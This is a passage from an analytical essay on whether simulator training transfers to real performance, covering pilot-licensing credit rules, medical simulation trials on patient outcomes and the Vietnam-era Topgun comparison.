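| Airline transport pilot | 1,500 | 100, in an approved course | 100, in an approved course |

Simulator time can replace at least half the hours required for an instrument rating but only 6 to 13 percent of those required for a private certificate. This makes sense because a pilot flying on instruments relies on dials, which a cheap device can reproduce, while a beginner has to learn what the runway looks like from the air. Private and commercial students also get twice as much simulator credit at a Part 142 centre, so the FAA is in effect giving credit for the teaching as well as the simulator.

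The credit also depends on the type of device. The FAA's *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification* distinguishes full flight simulators (levels A to D), flight training devices (levels 4 to 7) and simpler aviation training devices. A student can count up to 20 hours towards the instrument rating in an advanced aviation training device, but only 10 in a basic one. Flying magazine reports that the FAA had cut the credit for these devices to 10 hours. The agency tried to fast-track a return to 20 in December 2014, but two negative comments triggered a review, and it did not restore the limit until 2016.

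Some flying is compulsory however much simulator time counts. Instrument students must spend at least three hours with an instructor in an aeroplane during the two months before the test, and make a 250-nautical-mile flight under instrument rules. The airline certificate limits how much simulator time counts, but also requires at least ten hours of it. Six of those must be in a level C or D simulator of a large aircraft, where applicants practise stalls, upsets and bad weather.

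### Europe's new simulator classes

A European private licence requires 45 hours of instruction, of which 5 can be in a simulator, according to *FCL.205.A PPL(A)* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The European airline transport licence, like the American one, requires 1,500 hours and accepts up to 100 in simulators.

Europe is also changing how it classifies simulators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), most of which applies from 30 April 2028, each simulator is rated "none", "generic", "representative" or "specific" on each of 14 features, depending on how closely that feature matches a particular aircraft. The regulation converts the old classes into the new ratings, and three of these conversions show why a single ranking was unsatisfactory.

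| Feature | Procedures trainer (FNPT II) | Flight training device (FTD 2) | Full flight simulator (level D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit layout | Generic | Specific | Specific |
| Aircraft systems | Generic | Specific | Specific |
| Handling on the ground | Generic | None | Specific |
| Outside view | Generic | None | Specific |
| Motion | None | None | Specific |

The flight training device is better for learning where the switches are, and the procedures trainer is better for practising a landing by eye. When pilots train for a type rating, the qualification to fly a particular model of aircraft, schools will be able to match each exercise to a device with the right features. *EASA's 2028 FSTD rules create new course design options for ATOs* (AFM) points out that some exercises could then move out of full flight simulators, provided the school can justify its choice. Matching exercises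 to features is close to the comparison of cues, decisions and responses described earlier, although a feature rating doesn't measure transfer.

The number of creditable hours changes less. Other licences will still refer to the old classes, with a table of equivalents. Helicopter students, however, will be able to count up to 10 simulator hours towards the 45 required for a private licence, if at least half of those 10 are in a device that represents the helicopter they will use for the test. The school must also show that the device suits its course.

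EASA (2026) says the new framework includes standards for touchscreen cockpits and extended reality, including virtual-reality headsets. EASA approved a virtual-reality helicopter trainer in 2021, and the FAA approved one in 2024. But a headset alone won't earn credit under the old classes, because the regulation requires physical controls. For most devices used to practise manual flying, the force needed to move those controls must also change with the flight conditions. Schools can use simpler equipment for some type-rating exercises, but that time doesn't count towards the required simulator hours.

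### What an hour-for-hour credit assumes

These rules count an hour in the simulator as an hour in the aircraft until the student reaches the limit, after which further simulator hours don't count. But the measured savings in aircraft time tend to shrink with each added simulator hour. By Povenmire and Roscoe's results, an hour-for-hour credit would have been too low for three hours in the trainer, about right for seven and too high for eleven. The private-pilot limits of 2.5 and 5 hours therefore look cautious, though the estimates were imprecise and came from one trainer around 1970.

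The instrument rating shows what a limit implies at different ratios. Suppose that a student needs exactly 40 hours in the aircraft to become proficient, and spends 20 hours in a device first. If each device hour saves *r* hours of flying, the student still needs 40 − 20*r* hours in the aircraft. Callender, in *Transfer and Cost Effectiveness as Guides to Simulator/Flight Training Device Use*, uses example prices of $100 an hour for the aircraft and $50 for the device, which give these costs:

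| Ratio | Aircraft hours needed | Flying still needed after the legal minimum of 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 0 | $3,000 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | $4,000 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 15 | $4,500 |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | $5,000 |

Training entirely in the aircraft would cost $4,000, so the device saves money only if the ratio is above 0.5. The rule gives the student 20 hours of credit in every row. If the ratio is 0.25, a student who takes the test as soon as the rule allows is 15 flying hours short of proficiency. The 20-hour limit on credit keeps the shortfall to at most 20 hours, though it doesn't change the ratio. At a Part 142 centre, where 30 hours count, the shortfall could reach 30.

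A constant ratio also doesn't show which device hours are worth crediting. If each of the first five device hours saved an hour of flying, each of the next five saved half an hour, and each of the last ten saved six minutes, the 20 hours would save 8.5 hours of flying. The last ten would earn as much credit as the first ten but save only one hour of flying.

The final flight test should catch students who aren't ready, so crediting too much simulator time may lead to failed tests and extra lessons more often than to unsafe pilots. But a test lasts a few hours and can't cover every kind of weather or decision. Authorities require experience partly to cover what the test leaves out, and an hour spent repeating one approach in a simulator is a poor substitute for that experience.

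For many private pilots the credit makes no difference, because they train for well over the 40-hour minimum. Callender cites a 2006 FAA figure that applicants had as many as 75 hours on average. Simulator time shortens the course for these students only if they learn from it, however many hours the rule credits.

### Learning a new aircraft without flying it

Experienced airline pilots can train for a new type of airliner entirely in a simulator. In Europe, their first landing in the real aircraft may then be on a passenger flight, with an instructor beside them. EU rules require most of these pilots to already have 1,500 hours or 250 flights on airliners if the course uses a level C simulator, and 500 hours or 100 flights if it uses level D (EUR-Lex, 2026).

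In the Commission's table of equivalents, levels C and D differ only in sound, vibration and the outside view. The rule therefore treats improvements in those three features as worth up to 1,000 hours of airline experience. That seems very generous, since extra realism helped little in most of the medical and motion experiments.

The American rule, in the eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device*, also depends on experience. Jet pilots with 500 hours in that type, for example, can take the whole type-rating test in a level C or D simulator. Those without enough experience must fly part of the test in the aircraft, including a take-off and landing, or accept a restriction on acting as captain. Flying 25 hours under supervision removes the restriction.

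Both rules rely on a pilot's earlier flying to make up for what the simulator leaves out. This is reasonable when the old and new aircraft respond similarly, but riskier when a familiar control behaves differently, as the rudder pedals did on Flight 587's Airbus. Europe requires extra simulator training for pilots who switch between jets and propeller airliners.

European rules also restrict some exercises to simulators and others to real aeroplanes. Pilots of large airliners can't practise wind shear or stall recovery in the aircraft itself. But before their first airliner course, most must complete at least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane, not counting the flight to and from the practice area. This fits the experiments in which simulator practice helped pilots with upsets but didn't make them proficient in the air.

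### Crediting competence instead of hours

Evidence-based training replaces much of an airline pilot's fixed list of test manoeuvres with scenarios chosen using data. The international programme's designers used accident reports, recordings from ordinary flights and observations by people riding in the cockpit to identify the problems that crews of each generation of aircraft handle badly or meet often, and to decide how often pilots should practise them. Airlines can add problems from their own flights.

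In the simulator, an instructor first observes the crew in a realistic flight, then trains them on manoeuvres and further scenarios. The instructor looks for specific behaviours and uses them to grade competencies such as manual flying, communication and decision making, usually from 1 to 5. A pilot who does not respond to a colleague's warning might get a low grade for communication even if the landing is good.

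In Europe, these grades have legal force. Pilots must normally renew a type rating every year, and a successful assessment in an approved evidence-based programme counts in full as the proficiency check. Pilots who leave the programme after failing to show acceptable competence can't use the rating until they pass an assessment or check.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on instructors' judgement. Instructors who watch the same crew can disagree about which competency was at fault and how serious the fault was, so airlines have to train them to grade consistently and check that they do. Even if they all agree, they could be wrong, because they could all approve a habit that works only in the simulator. For the same reason, rising grades are weak evidence that a programme works. A better evaluation would use recorded flights to compare how often its pilots and pilots trained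 the old way mishandle similar events.

The multi-crew pilot licence applies the same idea to beginners. Since 2006, international standards have allowed airlines to train co-pilots for a particular kind of cockpit from the start, in a course of at least 240 hours of real and simulated flight. Students advance by showing competence at each stage, and much of the course is in simulators with two pilots. European rules exempt these students from the 70 hours in command that other pilots need before their first airliner course.

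The licence gives students far more practice at working as a crew, but less at making decisions alone in real weather. The effect of this trade-off is hard to judge because airlines often select these students carefully and hire them afterwards. If the students do well as co-pilots, selection may explain some of their success. A fair evaluation would compare them with conventionally trained pilots who had passed the same selection, and follow both groups until some became captains.

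### The dispute over 1,500 hours

The US has moved in the opposite direction. Until 2013, an American airline could hire a co-pilot with a commercial certificate and about 250 hours. After the Colgan crash, Congress required co-pilots to hold an airline transport certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours. Military pilots can get a restricted form of the certificate with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees can get it with 1,000. In every case, at most 100 of these hours can come from simulators.

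Pilots' unions defend the rule by arguing that real flying exposes pilots to weather, fatigue and mistakes that can't be scheduled in a course. They also point out that fatal airline accidents became much rarer after Congress acted. But the same law introduced stall and upset training, and other safety measures took effect in those years, so no one can tell from the accident record how much the extra hours contributed.

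Regional airlines, which hire most new airline pilots, argue that the rule reduces the supply of pilots and contributes to the loss of flights to small towns. They say many of the hours teach little about airline work because pilots log them instructing or towing banners in light aircraft. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed. In 2022 the FAA refused Republic Airways' request to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 hours. The next year, the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to raise the simulator limit from 100 hours to 250.

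The Pilot Source Study, a series of analyses, compared new pilots' backgrounds with their training records at regional airlines. Pilots with more hours did not generally do better in training, while graduates of aviation degree courses tended to do well. This is evidence against using total hours as a measure of skill. However, many of the researchers worked at universities that teach such courses, and doing well in airline training is not the same as flying safely years later.

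The unions are most persuasive in arguing for varied experience, and the airlines in arguing against counting every hour equally. A rule requiring particular kinds of experience, such as flying in winter weather or at busy airports, would address both arguments better than requiring more total hours. Raising the simulator limit to 250 hours would be hard to justify from transfer ratios, since nobody has measured how much flight time the last 150 hours would save. The increase might still make sense if those hours covered emergencies that pilots can't safely practise in the air.

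### Refresher training on the railways

The US rail regulator faces a narrower version of this decision. Its rules require hands-on refresher training for people who work on train brakes, but during the Covid-19 pandemic it gave companies waivers to use simple computer simulations instead. It then commissioned a review to help decide what standard such training should meet.

Kourtellis, Staes and Bruzek (2025), in *Web-based Simulator Training and Skill Transfer*, concluded that low-fidelity simulators can teach and maintain skills, often about as well as expensive ones. One trial they cite found no significant difference between cheap and realistic mannequins for teaching doctors to put breathing tubes into newborns. They warn that trainees can become too used to a simulator's routines, and recommend varied scenarios.

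The review only weakly supports replacing hands-on brake training. Most of its evidence comes from other fields, and some citations don't match the claims. Kourtellis and colleagues support a finding about aviation students' piloting skills with a paper that, judging by its title, studied nursing students. They support a finding that low-fidelity practice transferred to real resuscitation with a paper whose title refers to high-fidelity simulation. They also call for research on whether simulator skills transfer to real rail maintenance and last for six months to a year.

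Limiting the waivers to refresher courses is sensible, because experienced workers already know what a brake looks and feels like. The FAA similarly lets instrument pilots use an approved training device for all the practice needed to keep their rating current, but not for all the training needed to earn it. But a refresher should also restore what people have forgotten, and a screen can't restore the feel of a worn part. The regulator could test this by assigning workers at random to the two kinds of refresher, then asking both groups some months later to find faults planted in real brakes.

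## Checking whether simulator training improves patient care

Hospitals can check simulator training against real outcomes more easily than airlines can. They record infections, birth injuries and deaths among thousands of patients, whereas airliner crashes are too rare to show whether one course works better than another. But most studies of medical simulators don't measure effects on patients. Some that do have found large benefits, but several big randomised trials have found little or none.

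### Four levels of outcome

Researchers can look for the effect of training at four levels. The first is the trainee's score in the simulator or on a written test. The second is the trainee's behaviour with patients, such as the number of errors a surgeon makes during an operation. The third is what happens to those patients, such as whether they get an infection. The fourth is patient outcomes across a hospital or region, including patients whose doctors and midwives never took the course.

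*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies that compared simulator training with no training. The 910 measurements in these studies cover the first three levels. The effects below are in standard deviations, with ranges where Cook and colleagues averaged several kinds of measure separately.

| What the studies measured | Measurements | Average effect | Average effect in randomised trials |
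|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 118 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Skill in a simulator | 690 | 1.09 to 1.18 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| Behaviour with patients | 70 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.85 to 1.01 |
| Results for patients | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Only 109 of the 690 skill measurements used a different simulator from the one people had trained on, so most show improvement at the practice task. The 32 patient results mix discomfort and procedure success with complications and survival. Two-thirds of the studies had no control group and tested the same people before and after training.

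In the randomised trials, simulator training had about as large an effect on behaviour as on simulator skill, but a smaller effect on patients. Because each row of the table comes from different studies of different procedures, the table can't show how much of any one gain was lost between the simulator and patients.

Simulator training also shows a benefit more easily when the comparison group gets no training. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, more than 100 studies have compared simulation with other ways of teaching, and its advantage in knowledge and skills was small.

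### From virtual reality to the operating room

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching a camera picture. Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether 16 trainee surgeons at Yale would operate better after practising on a computer (*Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, 2002). Trainees had to hold a sphere inside a cube with one virtual instrument and touch it with an electric cutting tool in the other hand, a task that looked nothing like an operation.

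Four experienced surgeons did the task ten times each to set the standard. Eight of the 16 trainees, picked at random, practised until they matched it with both hands twice in a row, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour. The other eight had only their normal training. Each trainee then separated a real patient's gallbladder from the liver, under a supervisor who didn't know which group the trainee was in. Two surgeons, who also didn't know the trainees' groups, watched the videos and noted minute by minute which of eight defined errors occurred.

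The trained group averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the control group 7.38. Supervisors took over the instruments on six recorded occasions, all in the control group. The trained group was also 29 percent faster, but this difference was not statistically significant. The abstract reports the 29 percent figure but omits the lack of significance.

The simulator may not explain the whole result, because one of the researchers supervised every practice session and coached the trainees to avoid errors, while the control group had no such coaching. The errors also belong to the second level of outcome, because Seymour and colleagues did not connect them with harm to patients, and one of the eight was just a failure to make progress. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that a medical simulator doesn't have to look realistic to be useful.

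Larsen, Soerensen and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery*, used a more lifelike simulator with 24 trainee gynaecologists in Denmark. The simulator group practised removing a fallopian tube until they reached an expert standard twice in a row, which typically took 28 simulated operations and just over seven hours. In their first real operation, they scored 33 on a scale from 10 to 50, about the level of someone who has done 20 to 50 keyhole operations. The control group scored 23, the level of a novice. The typical operation took 12 minutes in the simulator group and 24 in the control group.

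By the aviation measure, seven hours of practice for 12 minutes saved is a transfer effectiveness ratio of less than 0.03. That counts only one operation, though, and the benefit may last longer. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* lists a Swedish trial from 2007 in which 13 trainees each did their first ten gallbladder removals, and those with virtual reality training did better. (At least four other trials on its list used pigs or pig organs for the test, which makes them closer to the second-simulator experiments in aviation.)

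Both Seymour and Larsen had trainees practise to an expert standard instead of for a fixed time, a method known as mastery learning. The B-52 refuelling trainer also became effective once pilots had to reach a standard. But neither surgical trial compared mastery learning with a fixed number of sessions. Cook and colleagues found larger effects with mastery learning for most outcomes, but the differences were rarely statistically significant.

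Surgical trials seldom go on to count complications, and Larsen and colleagues give good reasons. A supervisor must make sure that a novice's patient does as well as the supervisor's own, and steps in if something goes wrong. Complication rates may therefore look the same in both groups even if one is far more skilled. A trial large enough to find the remaining difference would need more trainees than exist.

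Dawe, Windsor and colleagues reviewed 17 randomised trials and 3 other comparisons in *A systematic review of surgical skills transfer after simulation-based training*. Half were on gallbladder removal and half on endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut with a flexible camera. Trainees who had reached a set standard in a simulator made fewer errors with patients and got better overall ratings, though not every measure improved. In most of the studies, simulator training was added to ordinary training. Only two compared simulator training alone with training on patients. Training on patients worked better for examining the lower part of the bowel, and the two methods worked equally well for examining the whole of it. The review therefore supports adding simulators to ordinary training much more strongly than using them to replace practice on patients.

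### Catheters and difficult births

Some of the best evidence on patients' health comes from a course on inserting central venous catheters, tubes placed in a large vein in the neck or chest. Bacteria that enter along the tube can cause a dangerous blood infection. Barsuk and colleagues developed the course for trainee doctors, who must pass a test on a simulator before they insert a catheter in an intensive care patient.

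*Simulation Sensation*, an article in The Hospitalist, reports that the training raised doctors' scores on the simulator and reduced how many times they had to push the needle into real patients. When a community hospital adopted the course, trainees' average score for insertions in the neck rose from 10.3 to 27.0 out of 29. In the 23 months before the course, the intensive care unit had 20 infections in 5,235 catheter-days (one catheter in place for one day), or 3.82 per 1,000. In the 21 months after it began, there were 6 in 4,670, or 1.29 per 1,000. The rate fell by 74 percent after adjusting for how ill the patients were, with a margin of error from 26 to 91 percent.

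The other leading example is shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Pulling on the head can damage the nerves that control the arm. Staff can free the shoulder with a few recognised manoeuvres, such as delivering the baby's rear arm first. In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol started a one-day emergencies course for all its maternity staff that included 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia.

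Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training*, compared births before and after the course began. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, injuries of all kinds fell from 9.3 to 2.3 percent of babies with shoulder dystocia. The magazine also reports that Draycott had consulted for the company that makes the birthing simulator. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2015) followed the hospital for 12 years after the course began. The table combines its results with birth numbers from a review by Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*.

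| Southmead Hospital | 1996–99, before training | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births recorded as shoulder dystocia | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Of these, staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Of these, baby had a nerve injury | 7.4% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Nerve injuries per 1,000 births | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

### Why before-and-after comparisons leave doubt

The catheter and childbirth results both compare one period with an earlier one, and other things can change between them. Deresinski and Price, in *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*, point out that Northwestern Memorial Hospital, where Barsuk's team first studied the course, had introduced several infection-control measures in all its intensive care units in 2005, including better hand hygiene, full body drapes and a stronger antiseptic. These can prevent infections regardless of who inserts the catheter. A hospital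 may also start a course because it has just had an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without the course.

Training can change what staff record. Midwives who have learned to recognise shoulder dystocia may start to write down mild cases they would once have ignored. The share of cases with an injury then falls even if no baby is any safer. This seems to have happened at Southmead between the second and third periods, when the injury rate per case almost halved but the rate per birth hardly changed. It can't explain the larger fall between the first and second periods, because staff recorded shoulder dystocia equally often in both.

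The patients may change too. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011) reports that nerve injuries at another maternity service fell from 0.40 to 0.14 percent of vaginal births after training. Over the same period, the mothers became lighter and the babies smaller, which makes a stuck shoulder less likely. The training was still associated with fewer injuries after the analysis adjusted for such differences, but a statistical adjustment can only account for what the hospital measured.

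Papageorgiou and colleagues found improvements in 37 of 42 studies of PROMPT, the training package that grew out of the Southmead course. That count probably overstates how often the training helps, because hospitals where nothing improved have less reason to publish. The evidence from individual hospitals can also be weak. At the review's own hospital in Hannover, nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases of shoulder dystocia to 1 in 23, but that difference could easily be chance, and the share of births recorded as shoulder dystocia nearly doubled.

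### Gains that did not reach the patient

Helping Babies Breathe is a one-day course on what to do when a newborn does not start breathing. Staff learn to dry and stimulate the baby, clear the airway by suction and, if necessary, pump air into the lungs with a bag and mask. In *A one-day "Helping Babies Breathe" course*, Ersdal, Vossius and colleagues (2013) studied the training in a rural Tanzanian hospital. They retested staff on a simulator seven months after the course and looked at how staff treated real babies.

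Laerdal, which makes the training manikin, reports that the share of staff who passed the simulated resuscitation rose from 18 to 74 percent after the course. It also reports that in the delivery room, the number of babies who received suction or ventilation did not change, and staff stimulated babies less often. A hospital that checked only the simulator scores would have judged the course a great success.

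Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues (2017) ran a stronger test in the Netherlands, reported in *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*. They randomly assigned 24 maternity units to either a day of teamwork training in a simulation centre or no such training, and followed 28,657 women. The main outcome combined five complications, including severe bleeding, injury from shoulder dystocia and a low Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. The odds of having any of these complications were the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.0, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.3).

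Two separate results did differ. Injuries from shoulder dystocia halved, though the margin of error came close to including no effect, and invasive treatment for severe bleeding roughly doubled. The increase in treatment could mean teams recognised dangerous bleeding sooner or treated some women too aggressively. A smaller Dutch trial of team training, *Effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention*, included 8,123 women and also found no effect on complications.

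The Scottish trial THISTLE tested PROMPT itself. Its published plan, *THISTLE*, explains that the earlier successes came from "enthusiastic early adopter single-centres", so nobody knew whether ordinary hospitals could repeat them. Twelve large maternity units each sent four staff to a two-day course for trainers, who then had to train everyone else in their units. The units started in three randomly chosen groups, six months apart, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison.

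Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, report results for 87,204 births. The share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes rose from 1.32 percent before training to 1.59 percent after, but the rate was also changing over time regardless of training. When they adjusted for that trend and used the randomly assigned start dates, the odds of a low score were 21 percent lower with training, just short of statistical significance. When they used the dates on which units actually started, the odds were almost the same with and without training (odds ratio 1.01).

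If the training had caused the 21 percent reduction, using the true dates should have made the effect clearer, but the effect disappeared. The second analysis has a weakness too, because units that chose to start early or late may differ in other ways. Papageorgiou and colleagues wrongly list the trial under "worsened outcomes", a description that fits the raw rates but neither analysis. Overall, the trial did not demonstrate an effect of the programme as Scottish units carried it out.

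### Where the benefit may have gone

In Scotland, two of the 12 units did not introduce the course, and its content varied widely among the rest. Uneven uptake can explain a weak result, but the result still counts against the programme, because a health service that buys the course will get the same uptake unless it changes something.

Skills also fade after training. Midwives who took Helping Babies Breathe elsewhere scored 95 percent on a practical test straight after the course and 81 percent four months later. Four months after a refresher, they still scored 93 percent. Van de Ven, Fransen and colleagues reanalysed the Dutch trial in *Does the effect of one-day simulation team training in obstetric emergencies decline* and found that training reduced shoulder dystocia injuries only in the first three months. They recommend repeating it every three months. That may be sensible, but their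 evidence is weak, because they chose the analysis after the trial was over and the injury rates in those months, 0.06 percent with training and 0.26 percent without, amount to roughly two injuries against nine.

The study at the Tanzanian hospital provides better evidence for frequent practice. *Frequent brief on-site simulation training and reduction in 24-h neonatal mortality* (Mduma, Ersdal and colleagues, 2015) describes a programme that put a manikin in the labour ward, where staff practised in pairs for about three minutes a week and had a 40-minute session each month. Staff stimulated 16.3 percent of babies, up from 14.5 percent the year before, and used suction on more babies. Deaths in the first 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000.

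The fall in deaths only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040), and this was again a before-and-after study. Surprisingly, staff ventilated fewer babies after the training. Prompt stimulation may have got more babies breathing by themselves, or fewer babies may have been in trouble that year, in which case the training explains less of the fall in deaths.

Mduma (2021), in *Optimizing Helping Babies Breathe implementation in a resource limited setting*, followed the hospital for six years and estimated that about 250 more babies survived than the first year's death rate would predict, after adjusting for differences in risk. Survival fell when new staff without the training replaced trained midwives, and rose again around refresher courses. A single baseline year is a weak basis for the total, but the changes in survival are consistent with staff turnover reducing the benefit.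 Vadla and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in newborns ventilated within the first minute of life*, studied a similar programme and found that the share of non-breathing babies whom staff ventilated rose from 8.5 to 12.9 percent during the training, then fell to 10.6 and 9.4 percent in the years after it.

Staff on busy wards find it hard to keep simulation training going. *Impact of in situ simulation training on quality of postnatal stabilization* describes a newborn unit that planned three to five sessions a week but managed only 2.6, mainly because staff had patients to look after. Teamwork did not improve, but the teams' scores before training were already so high that there was little room for improvement.

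In a Cochrane review summarised by Papageorgiou and colleagues, Merriel and colleagues examined 11 randomised trials of interactive emergency training with more than 300,000 patients. They concluded that such training may make little or no difference to survival. Neither the place of training nor the share of staff trained consistently predicted which courses worked, so these explanations remain plausible but unproven.

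### The Tanzanian trial of 2025

The most encouraging large trial combined frequent practice with remedies for several of the other problems. The Safer Births programme gave 30 Tanzanian health facilities regular on-site simulation training led by local staff, new equipment, and a system for using their own data to decide what to practise. Facilities started at different times over three years, as in Scotland. The programme covered about 300,000 mothers and babies, according to the Global Financing Facility (2025), one of its funders.

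Stillbirths and deaths in the first week fell from 16.6 to 13.9 per 1,000 births, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Safer Births Bundle of Care reduces perinatal mortality in Tanzania* (2025). The adjusted reduction was 16 percent, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 25 percent. Maternal deaths fell from 240 to 60 per 100,000 births, though the trial's main purpose was to measure deaths of babies.

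Results varied widely around the average, with no change in the Tabora region and a 49 percent rise in deaths of babies in Mwanza. The trial also can't separate the effect of the simulators from that of the equipment, the data and the local leaders, since every facility got all of them together. Buyers of manikins alone should not expect the same result. A second phase, registered as *Scaling up safer births bundle of care*, will study a wider roll-out in the five regions before the government decides on a national one.

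### Choosing an outcome that training can change

Researchers should measure an outcome that the taught skill can affect. Practice in freeing a baby's shoulder can prevent nerve injuries but not most severe bleeding. A combined outcome like the one in the Dutch trial gives researchers more events to count, but most of those events may be unrelated to a particular skill and hide a real improvement in one rare injury.

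Detecting a change in a rare outcome takes a very large study. Suppose nerve injuries occur in 1.5 of every 1,000 births, as at Southmead before the training, and a course halves them. Researchers would need about 31,000 births in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Southmead's figures cover about 4,000 births a year, so one group alone would take almost eight years. If researchers instead measured how often staff used a recognised manoeuvre, they could detect a rise from 46 to 66 percent with about 93 cases of shoulder dystocia in each group, or fewer than 5,000 births. Trials that randomise whole hospitals need larger samples for either measure, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results.

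For a single hospital, the best main outcome is usually how staff behave with patients, provided that other research has linked the behaviour to patients' health. The behaviour must also be clearly right or wrong. "Used a recognised manoeuvre when the shoulder was stuck" qualifies, but "number of babies ventilated" does not, because a lower number can mean either neglect or healthier babies. A better measure is how many of the babies who needed ventilation got it, and how quickly.

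Whoever runs the study should also record each earlier step, starting with who attended the training and how they scored in the simulator. In Tanzania in 2013, these records showed that staff had learned the skill but weren't using it, which suggested that they needed more practice on the ward. In Scotland, the problem began before some staff had received any training. These two failures need different remedies, but measuring only deaths or Apgar scores would not have distinguished them.

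The study should still include patient results, even if one hospital has too few births to give a conclusive answer. Reporting injuries per birth as well as per diagnosed case is safer, as is counting possible harms such as unnecessary invasive treatment. Several hospitals can then pool their figures. If they plan to train everyone eventually, they can draw lots for the order in which they start, which costs little and provides the comparison that Southmead lacked.

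## Judging combat training when the real task is rare

Hospitals can test childbirth training on real outcomes because births happen every day, but an army may wait decades for the war it trains for. When war comes, no commander will send untrained units into combat to serve as a control group. Combat also keeps changing, because opponents adapt to whatever worked last time. Researchers therefore rely mostly on unplanned comparisons, and the best known comes from the air war over Vietnam.

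### Topgun and the Air Force

Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiG fighters and lost 55 of their own, a much worse ratio than in Korea (Angevine, 2020, *Adapting to Disruption*). A Navy investigation found many faults, including too little air-combat training for crews of the F-4 Phantom, the main fighter of both the Navy and the Air Force.

When the bombing of North Vietnam stopped in late 1968, the Navy set up its Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun. Combat veterans taught there, and students fought mock battles against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. Graduates went back to train their squadrons. Large-scale air combat resumed in 1972, and by the middle of that year more than 200 naval aviators had attended the school.

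The Air Force kept its old training. Before the war, a standard six-month training period had included more than 100 practice missions against ground targets and only six against other aircraft. Pilots practised air combat only against aircraft like their own, with strict limits on manoeuvring to prevent accidents.

The table gives the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each American aircraft lost. The earlier ratios come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right* for the Navy and from HistoryNet for the Air Force. The later ones are Angevine's.

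| | 1965–68 | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 2.4 | 12 (24 shot down, 2 lost) |
| Air Force | 2.3 | 2 (48 shot down, 24 lost) |

This is better evidence than the before-and-after studies of single hospitals because the Air Force figures provide a comparison. Both services flew the F-4 against the same enemy and had the same break from fighting. If the Navy had improved only because MiG pilots got worse or the F-4 got better, the Air Force should have improved too.

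### Other explanations for the Navy's success

But the two services also had different missiles. The Navy's latest heat-seeking Sidewinder made 23 kills in 50 shots. The Air Force's latest version made 4 in 31 attempts, and the Navy's model didn't fit Air Force launchers. Topgun deserves some credit for how the Navy used its missiles, because instructors told students to avoid the unreliable radar-guided Sparrow. The Navy made 23 of its 24 kills with Sidewinders, while the Air Force made 30 of its 48 with Sparrows.

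Navy crews also returned to combat repeatedly, while the Air Force sent no pilot on a second tour until every pilot had done one. As a result, Air Force fighter pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft fell from over 500 hours in 1965 to 240 by June 1968. The aircraft explain less, since the Air Force's newest F-4 had a built-in gun and the Navy's had none.

William Sayers, a former military analyst writing in HistoryNet, argues that radar warning mattered most. Navy pilots attacked from the sea, where their own ships could watch for MiGs. Air Force pilots flew overland from Thailand, so enemy radar could track them for a long way while they had little warning. In 81 percent of American air combat losses, the crew noticed the attack too late or not at all.

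The Air Force's results support this argument. From January to July 1967, when MiGs attacked head-on, Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost two aircraft. The MiGs then switched to fast ambushes from behind, and in the last months of the 1968 campaign the Air Force shot down 20 MiGs and lost 22 aircraft. In August 1972 the Air Force opened a control centre called Teaball, which combined radar and intercepted radio messages to warn crews. From then on, the Air Force shot down 26 MiGs and lost six aircraft. After 10 May 1972, its best day, the Navy shot down 11 MiGs and lost three aircraft, a slightly worse ratio.

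The Navy's numbers are also very small. It scored eight of its victories on that one day in May. Angevine counts only F-4s among the Navy's losses but seems to count every type of aircraft among the Air Force's. With the third loss that HistoryNet includes, the Navy's ratio falls from 12 to about 8. HistoryNet's totals for the whole war, 56 victories and 12 losses, also imply that the Navy was already winning by more than 3 to 1 before 1972. A rise from there to 8 to 1 could easily be chance. (Comparisons with Korea have a similar problem. *Why America's Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) points out that the famous Korean ratio covered only one type of fighter, on combat patrols.)

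Topgun probably helped. Naval aviators came back from combat saying that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". Their opinion is better evidence than an ordinary trainee's because they had fought in real combat. But the school can't explain the whole fivefold rise. A fairer test would compare Navy crews who had attended with Navy crews who had not, since both had the same missiles and radar cover. Even that comparison would have to account for experience, because the Navy chose experienced crews for the course.

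### Instrumented exercises

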